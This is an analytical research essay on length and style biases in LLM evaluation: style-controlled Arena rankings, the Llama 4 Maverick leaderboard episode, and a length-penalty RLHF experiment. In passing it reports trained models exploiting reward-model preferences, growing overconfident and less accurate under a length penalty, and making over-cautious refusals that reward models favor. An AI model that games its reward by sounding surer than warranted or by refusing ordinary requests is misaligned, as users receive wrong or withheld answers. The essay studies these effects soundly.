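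The effect of style also depends on the prompt. Across all the French votes, code blocks had no detectable effect, but they were associated with 13% higher odds of winning on coding prompts and 6% lower odds on writing prompts. These effects largely cancel in the average, so a single weight near zero doesn't correct for code blocks on either type of prompt. The figures are tentative because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts with keyword rules they had not validated.

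The effect of bold text also varied with the length of the conversation. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when users voted after a single message, but 7% higher odds when they voted after several. Users choose whether to continue, so this doesn't show that longer conversations make people care less about formatting. Whatever the reason, a single weight on bold text will be too large for some conversations and too small for others.

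One remedy is to let the correction depend on the prompt. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward model with a component that analyzes the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly. This can help when, for example, a user asks for a detailed explanation. But a prompt-dependent correction requires the evaluator to estimate many more effects from the same number of verdicts.

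### Mediator or confounder

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator between the model and the verdict, while Li and colleagues call it a confounder. A confounder influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, as hot weather increases both ice cream sales and drownings.

An evaluator who adjusts for length as a mediator has to assume that nothing unmeasured influences both an answer's length and the verdict, and that it makes sense to change the length while everything else stays the same.

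Treating length as a confounder means regarding it as an outside influence that obscures what Li and colleagues call a model's "intrinsic ability". This assumes that length is not part of that ability and that no unmeasured factor connects the two. Strictly speaking, a confounder would be a common cause of the model's identity and the vote, and length can't be one because the choice of model affects length, not the reverse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Zheng and colleagues also call length a confounding factor, but they show it as a mediator in their causal diagram.

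The regression can't distinguish a confounder from a mediator, because the calculation is the same for both. Zoh and colleagues point out that a confounder, a mediator and a merely correlated predictor can produce identical correlations, and that researchers use the same statistical test for all three.

The mediator and confounder readings both fail if informativeness is unmeasured. Informativeness influences both length and the verdict, which the mediator reading rules out. It also makes length partly a sign of ability, which the confounder reading rules out. Li and colleagues mention such a case, a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

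A small calculation shows how much damage this can do. Suppose raters now reward useful text as well as padding. A hundred words of useful text add 1.0 to the log-odds, all of it deserved, and a hundred words of padding add 0.2, none of it deserved. If useful text and padding vary equally and independently, the regression gives every hundred words a weight of 0.6, the average of the two. Compare two models with a concise baseline that is equally good in other ways:

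| Model's extra text | Deserved win rate | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 useful words | 73% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 words of padding | 50% | 55% | 40% |

The raw score is accurate for the first model and only slightly too high for the second. The controlled score is too low for both, and by a larger margin. The regression does not reveal this overcorrection, because it fits the votes as well as a single length term can.

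Some evidence suggests that simple comparisons overstate the effect of length itself. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to change one attribute, such as length, and then rewrite the results to change it back. They compared the rewards for the two rewritten versions, so that side effects such as corrected typos would cancel out. For several leading reward models, this method showed a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of the average rewards for long and short answers. One of these models, designed to reduce length bias among other biases, had improved less than the simple comparison suggested and may have started to penalize complexity. Reber and colleagues studied reward models, not voters, and did not test a regression like Arena's, but the same confusion between length and content can affect both.

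### Comparing answers of equal length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate length from information by experiment in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They propose that a judge's view of an answer is roughly the sum of the answer's desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They estimate information mass with a form of entropy, a measure of how varied or unpredictable the content is.

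To test the first part, they instructed GPT-4 to answer the AlpacaEval questions in different ways while keeping the information mass about the same. A GPT-4 judge compared the results with GPT-4's ordinary answers. Biased, illogical, inconsistent and toxic answers won far less than half the time, as did verbose answers full of broad, unrelated details. Pasting the same answer three times tripled the length but also lowered the win rate below 50%. This judge evidently did not reward length for its own sake, unlike the process reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested.

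To test the second part, Hu and colleagues asked for concise or detailed answers. Detailed answers had more information mass than ordinary ones and won more often, while concise answers won less often. A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%. These results support the idea that judges mainly reward the information that comes with length. But asking for detail can change an answer in other ways, and the formula for combining the two parts is an assumption.

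Their alternative to regression is AdapAlpaca, which compares each new answer with a baseline answer from the same length range. They had GPT-4 write the baselines in five ranges, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. This method requires no length coefficient or assumption about the shape of the curve. They also recruited 25 people from the technology industry to judge the same pairs. The table shows win rates for the concise and enhanced prompts.

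| Model and prompt | LC win rate | Human raters, usual baseline | Human raters, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 35.2% | 10.8% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4, enhanced | 49.4% | 66.7% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 25.7% | 5.7% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 42.6% | 53.5% | 51.6% | 50.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 31.0% | 9.2% | 8.6% | 7.4% |
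| Qwen1.5 72B, enhanced | 40.6% | 46.6% | 43.2% | 44.0% |

The LC win rate estimates what would happen at equal length, so the human verdicts at matched length are the better test of it. Compared with those verdicts, it is 3 to 10 percentage points too low for the enhanced answers and 6 to 22 points too high for the concise ones. Hu and colleagues base their conclusion that the LC win rate is unreliable on the large gaps between the first two columns. That comparison is unfair because the human raters saw answers of different lengths and could reward the longer ones.

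One would expect these errors if the regression removes information along with length. The regression may also handle the concise answers poorly because they were probably almost always shorter than the baseline, leaving few comparisons at equal length to fit. The human raters did not have this problem at matched length, and they still rated the concise answers from Llama and Qwen poorly.

At matched length, the judge agreed with the human raters to within about 1 percentage point. This suggests that their remaining disagreement was largely about how much to reward length. Both could still have been biased toward the same tone or formatting.

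AdapAlpaca also indicates how much length contributes to the gains from training. The TÜLU 2 models wrote longer answers after direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The largest model's win rate rose by 8.3 percentage points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 when answers were matched for length. Matching length also reduced the two smaller models' gains by about 1.5 points or less, so most of the improvement was not due to length.

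Length matching may make the baseline easier to beat in some length ranges than in others, because GPT-4 may write worse answers when it has to meet a word limit. Against GPT-4's ordinary answers, the 600–800-word baselines won 71% of the time and the 800–1,000-word baselines won 67%, so the extra length had stopped helping. Matching also controls only for length, so in the earlier example of two equally long answers, the warmer one would still win 55% of the time.

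### When an imperfect control is good enough

A control can be wrong about many individual models and still improve the overall ranking if it removes more error than it adds, so these problems don't mean that an evaluator should publish only raw scores.

Suppose length shifts models' scores by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, and tone shifts them by independent amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1. Together they produce a typical error of about 55 Elo points. A control that removes 80% of the length effect, and nothing else, reduces this error to about 20 points. The ranking becomes much more accurate even though the tone effect is unchanged. It would improve less, or even get worse, if the control also removed differences in quality, or if the tone and length effects had partly cancelled out.

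The best evidence for this defence is that AlpacaEval agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena after the length adjustment. In the French data, however, Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven benchmarks that don't depend on votes, and the formatting-controlled ranking agreed slightly less with all seven than the raw ranking did. For the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.70 with formatting controls and to 0.64 with the full set of controls. None of the differences between the raw and formatting-controlled rankings was statistically significant.

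These results are compatible if AlpacaEval's adjustment mainly removed a bias of its judge that voters didn't share. The formatting that voters like may be a better sign of a model's quality, since the models that used the most formatting also tended to have the highest raw ratings. Benchmarks also test a narrower range of abilities than people use models for in conversation, so a ranking could become better for ordinary users without agreeing more with benchmarks. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which seems sensible when we can't tell from the evidence which is better.

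The defence also assumes that developers haven't chosen the uncontrolled features in order to win. In the example above, tone adds a modest error because some models happen to be warmer than others, for reasons unrelated to the score. Now suppose a developer makes 27 variants of a model, as many as Meta tested before Llama 4, and selects the one with the best length-controlled score. If the variants have equal quality and response length and differ only in tone, with the same standard deviation of 0.1, the best will on average score about two standard deviations above the mean. Selection alone therefore adds about 0.2 in log-odds, or 35 points.

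Only developers who search for gains from tone get them, so these gains no longer average out across the leaderboard. Goodhart's law then applies to tone as well. Warmth might begin as a sign that a model responds to its users' needs, but stop being one once developers select for warmth directly. The regression would still count the resulting wins as model strength, even if its length coefficient remained perfectly accurate.

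## Do models selected on controlled leaderboards drift toward uncontrolled style?

Models on Chatbot Arena seemed to become more emotional in the months after the site introduced style control. This is weak evidence that developers had switched to a feature that the control missed. The site's main ranking still did not control for style, so developers had reason to pursue votes of every kind, and the users of their products may simply have liked a warmer tone.

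### Arena's control for tone

LMSYS introduced style control on August 28, 2024. In April 2025, LMArena observed that recent models appeared more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. It gave no measurements of the trend but proposed controlling for emoji and emotional tone as well as length and formatting.

To measure tone, LMArena had Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and assign the chatbot's side to one of five classes. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" meant angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive. The table shows the weights from the full regression and from one without length and formatting.

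| Feature | Full regression | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Voters preferred cheerful answers to neutral ones, but length had more than eight times the weight of a very positive tone. Emoji had almost no weight of their own. But in the French votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that answers with one standard deviation more emoji had 3.3% higher odds of winning. They did not measure tone, so the emoji effect in their regression may reflect cheerfulness.

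The gap between very positive and neutral tone is 0.088 in the second regression and 0.054 in the full one. Length and formatting therefore account for almost two fifths of the larger gap, presumably because cheerful answers also tend to be longer or more formatted. The original style control must already have removed part of the advantage of a cheerful tone, even though it doesn't measure tone.

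LMArena also reported unadjusted win rates for each pair of tones. Each figure below is the win rate of the tone on the left against the tone at the top.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
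| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

Very negative answers beat neutral ones, which LMArena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. In such cases the user requested the tone, so it would be odd to call the preference a bias.

The 64% win rate of very positive over neutral answers greatly overstates what a developer could gain by making a model more cheerful. If the weights are plain changes in log-odds, going from neutral to very positive raises the win rate in an even match from 50% to 51.4%. The increase would be somewhat larger if LMArena standardized the tone classes as it does the other features, but the win rate would probably still be far below 64%. Most of the advantage of very positive answers must come from something else, such as stronger models writing more cheerfully or cheerful answers being longer. The regression could also underestimate the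 effect of tone, because one label for a whole conversation is a rough measure.

When LMArena controlled for length, formatting, emoji and tone, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Tone alone can't explain these changes, because the adjustment also included length, which had by far the largest weight. LMArena describes its analysis as observational and warns that a positive tone may correlate with better answers. It planned to extend the new control to every category of the leaderboard.

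### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for Maverick, the mid-sized model, and attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". That score put Maverick second, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Meta released a different version to the public.

*Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (The Verge, 2025) reports that Meta's materials described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality". LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and had not interpreted the site's policy as LMArena expected. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with all types of custom variants and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules. Meta also denied a separate rumor that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test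 sets.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as longer and more heavily formatted than other models' answers, with frequent emoticons. With style control, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. LMArena added the standard version a few days later, and it ranked 32nd.

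Both versions are called Maverick and presumably share most of their training, so much of the gap probably comes from the final stages of training. If they were about equally capable, a perfect style control would have moved the experimental version close to 32nd place. Arena's control, which adjusts for differences in token counts, headers, bold text and lists, moved it three places. Those differences did not capture whatever else voters liked about this version.

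Style may not explain the whole 27-place gap. The Decoder notes that neighboring models often have very close scores, so a modest difference in score can mean many places in rank. Meta's head of generative AI said that early problems with other companies' implementations had made the public models' quality uneven, which could have hurt the standard version. Tuning a model for conversation can also make it better at conversation. Still, these explanations would have to account for most of the gap before one could say that style control worked well on this model.

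The episode is much weaker evidence that style control pushed any developer toward uncontrolled features. Meta advertised the raw score, and the experimental version of Maverick had plenty of the controlled features as well as the uncontrolled ones. It looks like a model tuned to win votes by every available means. A developer trying to raise the style-controlled score would gain nothing from extra length or formatting, and would do better to work on tone.

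Formatting also remained popular later. In the French votes, which run to July 2026, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning when Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for the other formatting features, and 11% higher odds when they also controlled for length and language. Controlling for formatting lowered the ranks of two heavily formatted Mistral models, Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Small from 9th to 33rd. Their version numbers date them to December 2025 and March 2026, after style control had become Arena's default. The control removes the reward for formatting but adds no penalty, so a developer whose users like bold text has no reason to use less of it.

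### Choosing among private variants

Developers can also drift toward an uncontrolled style without intending to, by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that voters like best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard and 16 on the vision leaderboard, 43 in total. They found 10 from Google and none from academic labs. The models were anonymous, so they identified the developers by repeatedly asking each model who had made it, and some of the attributions may be wrong.

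Besides their two identical models, Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of Aya Vision 32B. Both had been candidates for release, and each was slightly better on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. A difference of 38 points corresponds to a 55% win rate. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, and Singh and colleagues say they chose the extreme ends of the scores, so the true difference may well be smaller. But a developer with two such candidates and no clear winner on its own tests could easily release the one voters preferred.

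How much a developer gains from testing many variants is unclear. In one place, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and in another, about 50 points from 20. The figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because the best of 20 should score higher than the best of 10. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. LMArena's much smaller estimate covers only gains from luck, not from real differences in how much voters like the variants.

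The operators first replied that they publish a score only for the model that a developer releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that a developer can still test dozens of models and release the one that scores best. He suggested a footnote for each top model with the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores.

In its longer response, LMArena argued that any substantial gain has to come from a substantial improvement in the model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. The first claim is true if "improvement" means that voters like the model more, but a variant can win by being warmer without being more accurate.

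LMArena's data could show how often this happens. If the variants that developers released were consistently warmer than the ones they dropped, but not longer or more heavily formatted, that would be good evidence of drift toward uncontrolled style. But according to Singh and colleagues, LMArena removes private battles from the data it publishes, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

Developers also learn from the prompts and votes their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI have each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In their fine-tuning experiment, Arena data more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard but did not raise accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MMLU accuracy was 66.5% with no Arena data, 64.4% when Arena data made up 30% of the training mix, and 65.9% at 70%.

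Singh and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. They may be right, but a flat MMLU score is also compatible with better answers to open-ended questions, because fine-tuning on conversations is unlikely to teach a model many new facts. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the questions rather than from style. In their data, 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word in January 2025.

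### What users want

The best measurements of how style changed over time come from *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), which used Arena votes and conversations from 2024 and 2025 to estimate what people value in a response. Voters preferred a positive tone to a neutral one and strongly disliked negative or tentative answers. Over the same period, models from OpenAI and Google became more assertive, while Anthropic's stayed about the same. OpenAI's models also became easier to read, while Anthropic's became more complex.

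Two of the three developers moved toward something that voters reward and style control does not measure. The third faced the same leaderboard but did not move, so developers evidently differ in how much they care about Arena or in what they think their users want.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to care about tone. Caoui notes that the company brought back GPT-4o after releasing the more capable GPT-5, because many users preferred the older model's style. It later announced GPT-5.1 as "warmer by default". OpenAI could learn from this experience, without a leaderboard, that warmth is popular.

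Caoui counts such changes as real benefits. He estimates that the value the average user got from the available models rose by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025, depending on whether people pick the best model for each prompt or stay with one company. More capable models account for 61% of the gain for the average user and 71% in coding. But when people want practical guidance, tone, readability and formatting account for 44% to 47% of the gain.

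If this is right, controlling for tone would overcorrect by removing something that many users value. But the estimate measures benefit by votes, which can show that people like a warm or assertive model but not whether it helped them. Someone who votes for flattery, or for a confident answer that turns out to be wrong, counts as better off.

None of this work compares selection with and without a style control. A developer could take the same set of variants, pick one by the raw score and another by the controlled score, and see which is warmer. Without such a comparison, the drift on Arena still has at least three plausible causes: the style control, the raw votes and ordinary demand for the product.

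### Do preference rankings still reflect ability?

If developers had improved style far more than ability, rankings based on preferences should agree poorly with tests that have correct answers. The evidence from two 2026 studies is mixed, partly because their research questions differ.

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) turned five well-known benchmarks into open-ended questions and had judges compare the models' answers in pairs. They ranked the models with a Bradley-Terry regression and compared this ranking with the models' actual accuracy. The two agreed closely, with Kendall's tau above 0.79 across the benchmarks. Tau is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 when they agree on only half the pairs. On four of the five benchmarks, swapping 6% to 9% of the pairs would have recovered the correct order. Correcting for style and for judges'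 preference for their own answers made little difference.

On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Remeli and Hardt found that asking a weak judge to compare two answers, rather than to say whether each was correct, roughly halved the ranking error.

This is good news for pairwise comparisons, but the judges were language models and every question had a correct answer, so the result may not hold for human votes on open-ended prompts. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared Arena's human ranking with a judge's rankings, each produced by comparing every model against a different fixed opponent. Kendall's tau averaged only 0.48, so the two rankings ordered about 74% of pairs the same way. A judge whose rankings track accuracy may therefore still disagree with Arena's voters on about a quarter of pairs.

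Arena votes clearly contain information about ability, but they leave plenty of room for other influences. Caoui found that voters tended to favor models with high benchmark scores, and that high scores on knowledge tests were associated with more wins on every kind of prompt. High scores on coding tests were associated with more wins on mathematics and coding prompts, but fewer on writing and casual conversation.

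Paid usage can rank models differently from Arena. In April 2025, Willison observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 20th on Arena, although it processed more text than any other model on OpenRouter, a service through which companies and programmers buy access to many models. OpenRouter's ranking also reflects price, and a single large customer can change it. But its customers have to work with the results of the model they choose, unlike Arena voters, who can move on after one answer.

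In about 60% of the pairs in Remeli and Hardt's data, the two answers were both correct or both wrong, and the judges relied on superficial cues, such as whether an answer repeated itself. A ranking based only on these pairs still agreed fairly well with accuracy, with a Kendall's tau of 0.68 compared with about 0.8 for all pairs. Among those models, the more accurate ones also tended to write in ways that judges liked. This correlation helps a ranking as long as nobody exploits it, but a developer can change a model's style much more easily than its accuracy. The two versions of Maverick may have differed more in style than in accuracy.

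## Where does the pressure go when a policy is trained against a length-adjusted reward?

When a reward stops favoring length, training favors whatever else still raises the score, especially features that go with short answers in the starting model's writing. Expressed confidence is probably one of these features, because models tend to write more when they hedge. In the most direct experiment so far, a length penalty made a model's answers shorter, slightly more confident and much less accurate. The experiment was small, and the clear damage appeared only when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length.

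### Length and confidence in a two-feature example

Suppose responses differ only in length and expressed confidence, which are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.4, so shorter answers tend to be more confident. The reward model gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, with both measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average.

As noted earlier, training with a KL penalty scales each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the starting distribution is normal and the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the new distribution is also normal, with the same variances and correlation. Only the mean changes. Lamparth and colleagues derive it by completing the square:

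$$\text{new mean} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma c$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features and $c$ is the list of reward weights. With $\beta = 1$, the original reward gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Length rises by 0.8 standard deviations and confidence by only 0.1. If the evaluator now removes the length weight, the result is

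$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Confidence rises to 0.5 once the preference for length is removed from the reward, although the weight on confidence never changed. The original reward favored longer answers, which were less confident, and this had kept confidence down. Length also falls below its starting point, even though nothing penalizes it, much as responses kept shrinking in the speech-style experiment described earlier.

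This result depends on the KL penalty. The policy could give a short, hedged answer such as "probably 1912", but in this example the starting model seldom writes one. Because the KL term penalizes responses that are unusual for the starting model, the policy raises its confidence mostly by writing more of the short, confident answers it already produces.

More generally, removing a weight of $a$ from length changes the mean of any other feature by $-\rho a/\beta$, where $\rho$ is that feature's correlation with length. Features correlated with short answers therefore increase, while headers and lists, which usually appear in long ones, decrease. Lamparth and colleagues' formal definition of bias substitution counts a change in either direction, so a length penalty that also reduced the number of headers without improving quality would technically qualify. But an evaluator would worry mainly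 about the increases.

The same formula applies to quality. If informativeness has a correlation of 0.3 with length, removing the length weight lowers average informativeness by 0.3 standard deviations. If the correlation is −0.3, because the starting model's long answers are mostly padding, informativeness rises by the same amount. So a length adjustment can make a policy more overconfident and still improve it overall.

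The size of the adjustment matters too. The table shows four versions of the two-feature example.

| Adjustment | Remaining length weight | Mean length | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Regression on length alone | 0.2 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Full length weight removed | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Penalty twice the length weight | −1 | −1.2 | 0.9 |

The second row is the closest to a fitted style control. When a regression omits confidence, it estimates the length weight as 0.8 instead of 1, because longer answers lose some reward for being less confident. Subtracting this estimate leaves the policy's average length unchanged, so the control appears to work perfectly, but confidence still rises to 0.42. When the penalty is twice the original length weight, most of the increase in confidence comes from the penalty itself.

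Optimization can also shift to a feature that is uncorrelated with length. If length and confidence were independent, removing the length weight would leave confidence at 0.5, but the policy would stay much closer to the starting model. If a developer then trained harder, until the policy had moved as far as before, confidence would rise to about 1.12. This can happen unintentionally, because many training programs divide rewards by their standard deviation. Once length no longer adds to the variation in rewards, dividing by the smaller standard deviation enlarges the differences due to everything else.

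Real responses have many more features, and reward models are not simple weighted sums. The example shows how an unchanged preference for confidence can have a larger effect, but not how large that effect is in practice.

### The length-penalty experiment

In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues reported a test of this idea using ordinary, publicly available models. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. A larger model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored its responses and stayed fixed throughout training. The researchers subtracted a length penalty from each score:

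$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{model}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

The policy was trained with four random seeds at each of three length penalties, $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, for twelve runs in total. At $\lambda = 8$, a 200-token response loses 16 points.

The researchers trained the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Each run lasted 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens per response. To save computation, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

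They then measured response length on 50 new UltraFeedback prompts and accuracy on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They also asked the model 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which doesn't provide answer options. The model answered each trivia question and estimated the probability that its answer was correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answers were right.

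Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. To test sycophancy, the researchers challenged the model's answers and counted how often it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

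| Measure | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

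The penalty shortened responses as intended, and the multiple-choice results held steady. But at $\lambda = 8$, the model answered far fewer trivia questions correctly and sounded slightly surer of its answers. The changes in TriviaQA accuracy, confidence, calibration error and AUROC were all statistically significant at this setting. At $\lambda = 4$, they were mostly in the same direction but at or near the threshold for significance. Sycophancy did not change significantly at either setting.

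Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimization moved from length to confidence and made the model less accurate, which they call harmful bias substitution. Reinforcement learning alone can't explain the change, because the runs without a penalty roughly preserved the original model's accuracy and calibration. The problem also wasn't just that the model stated probabilities on the wrong scale, since rescaling them would improve calibration but leave accuracy and AUROC unchanged.

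Earlier research suggests that the policy may learn to sound more confident. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) found that reward models scored otherwise identical responses higher when they stated higher confidence. Reward models can even prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025) found that language models can write longer responses when they are uncertain, because they add qualifications and elaborate more. A length penalty therefore discourages hedging, and the reward model may score the response even higher without the hedges.

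### Overconfidence or a loss of accuracy?

The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 percentage points without a penalty and by 43 points with the strongest penalty. Most of this increase came from a 15-point fall in accuracy, while confidence rose by 4 points.

In the Gaussian example, confidence increases because the reward favors it. In the experiment, the penalty may instead have damaged the model's ability to answer trivia questions, with only a small shift toward confidence. The harm would be just as real, but most of it would be overcorrection or a side effect of training.

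The confidence measure is also indirect. Lamparth and colleagues trained the model on general requests, where responses rarely include a numerical probability, but measured its confidence by asking for a probability on trivia questions. They did not measure whether its ordinary responses became more assertive or hedged less, or test directly whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. They suggest comparing reward scores with stated confidence among responses to the same prompt, controlling for length, to see whether the trained policy earns more reward by sounding surer.

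Refusals could account for part of the fall in accuracy, since a trivia question that the model declines to answer counts as wrong. Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals but consider this explanation unlikely, and their figures suggest that refusals can't explain much. Calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy if all three are computed from the same answers. At $\lambda = 8$ the calibration error is 0.41 and the gap is 0.43, so the accuracy figure probably includes some answers without a usable confidence estimate, such as refusals or answers in the wrong format. But the difference is only about 2 points, compared with a 15-point fall in accuracy.

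The runs with the strongest penalty probably differed widely. The 95% confidence interval for their average accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions per run, sampling error alone would produce a much narrower interval, so most of the uncertainty must come from differences between random seeds. One or two runs may have deteriorated badly while the others changed little. Four runs are enough to show that a strong penalty can cause a large drop in accuracy, but too few to estimate the typical drop reliably.

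The experiment also used only one training dataset, one reward model and one small policy. A larger model might be better at shortening its answers without losing accuracy, or at finding other features that raise the reward. A separate audit using rewritten responses found that the same reward model has many other exploitable preferences, so confidence may not have been the only feature that changed.

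### A fixed penalty is not a fitted control

The researchers chose $\lambda$ in advance, whereas AlpacaEval and Arena fit their length adjustments to verdicts. A fitted adjustment should make the score roughly neutral with respect to length, but a fixed penalty can overcorrect and give short answers higher scores than equally good longer ones.

That probably happened here. Without a penalty, training lengthened the average response from 192 to 204 tokens. With a penalty of 4, the average fell to 188, so a penalty of about 3 would probably have kept length unchanged. The 256-token limit complicates this estimate, because it left responses little room to grow even if the reward model strongly favored length. Still, the highest penalty was well above the length-neutral level, and it was the only one that clearly reduced accuracy. The results at $\lambda = 4$ are more relevant to a well-fitted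 control. Accuracy fell by 4 points at that setting, but the confidence interval included zero.

The policy had also not finished adapting to the reward. At $\lambda = 8$, each token saved earns 0.08 points. With a KL penalty strength of 0.02, the optimal policy would multiply a response's odds by $e^4$, or about 55, for each token saved if the content score stayed the same. GRPO usually rescales rewards, so this figure isn't exact, but the observed reduction of 34 tokens is very small by comparison. Longer training could have produced much shorter answers and different side effects. Because the policy was still adapting, the Gaussian formula can suggest the direction of the changes in this experiment but not their size.

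A fitted control could avoid much of the damage seen at $\lambda = 8$, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to sound confident. In the Gaussian example, the regression on length alone kept responses at their original average length but still raised confidence from 0.1 to 0.42. The experiment didn't include a policy trained on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate or Arena's style-controlled score, so we don't know whether confidence would rise as much with those scores.

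### Refusals and sycophancy

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang et al., 2025) names excessive redundancy and excessive caution as patterns that reward models favor. A length penalty discourages redundancy, but a cautious refusal can be very short. Miao and colleagues included such a penalty among the methods they compared using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

Lamparth and colleagues report that the length-penalized policies' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training, and that the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues observed this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but they showed the refusals through examples and did not count them with and without the penalty. The unpenalized policy may have refused just as often, in which case the penalty did not make the problem worse.

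The length penalty seemed to help overall. Miao and colleagues compared several policies with one trained by their own method, which penalizes a change in the model's internal activations instead of a feature of the text. With Llama 3 8B, their policy beat the unpenalized one on 76% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 7%. Against the length-penalized policy, it won on 69% and lost on 9%. On harmlessness prompts, it won on 78% and lost on 10% against the unpenalized policy, and won on 52% and lost on 18% against the length-penalized one.

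The penalized policy therefore came much closer on harmlessness than on helpfulness. Over-cautious refusals could explain the difference, since refusing is less of a drawback on harmful requests than on ordinary ones. However, a policy trained with a KL penalty instead of a length penalty showed a similar pattern, so these results don't isolate an effect of length.

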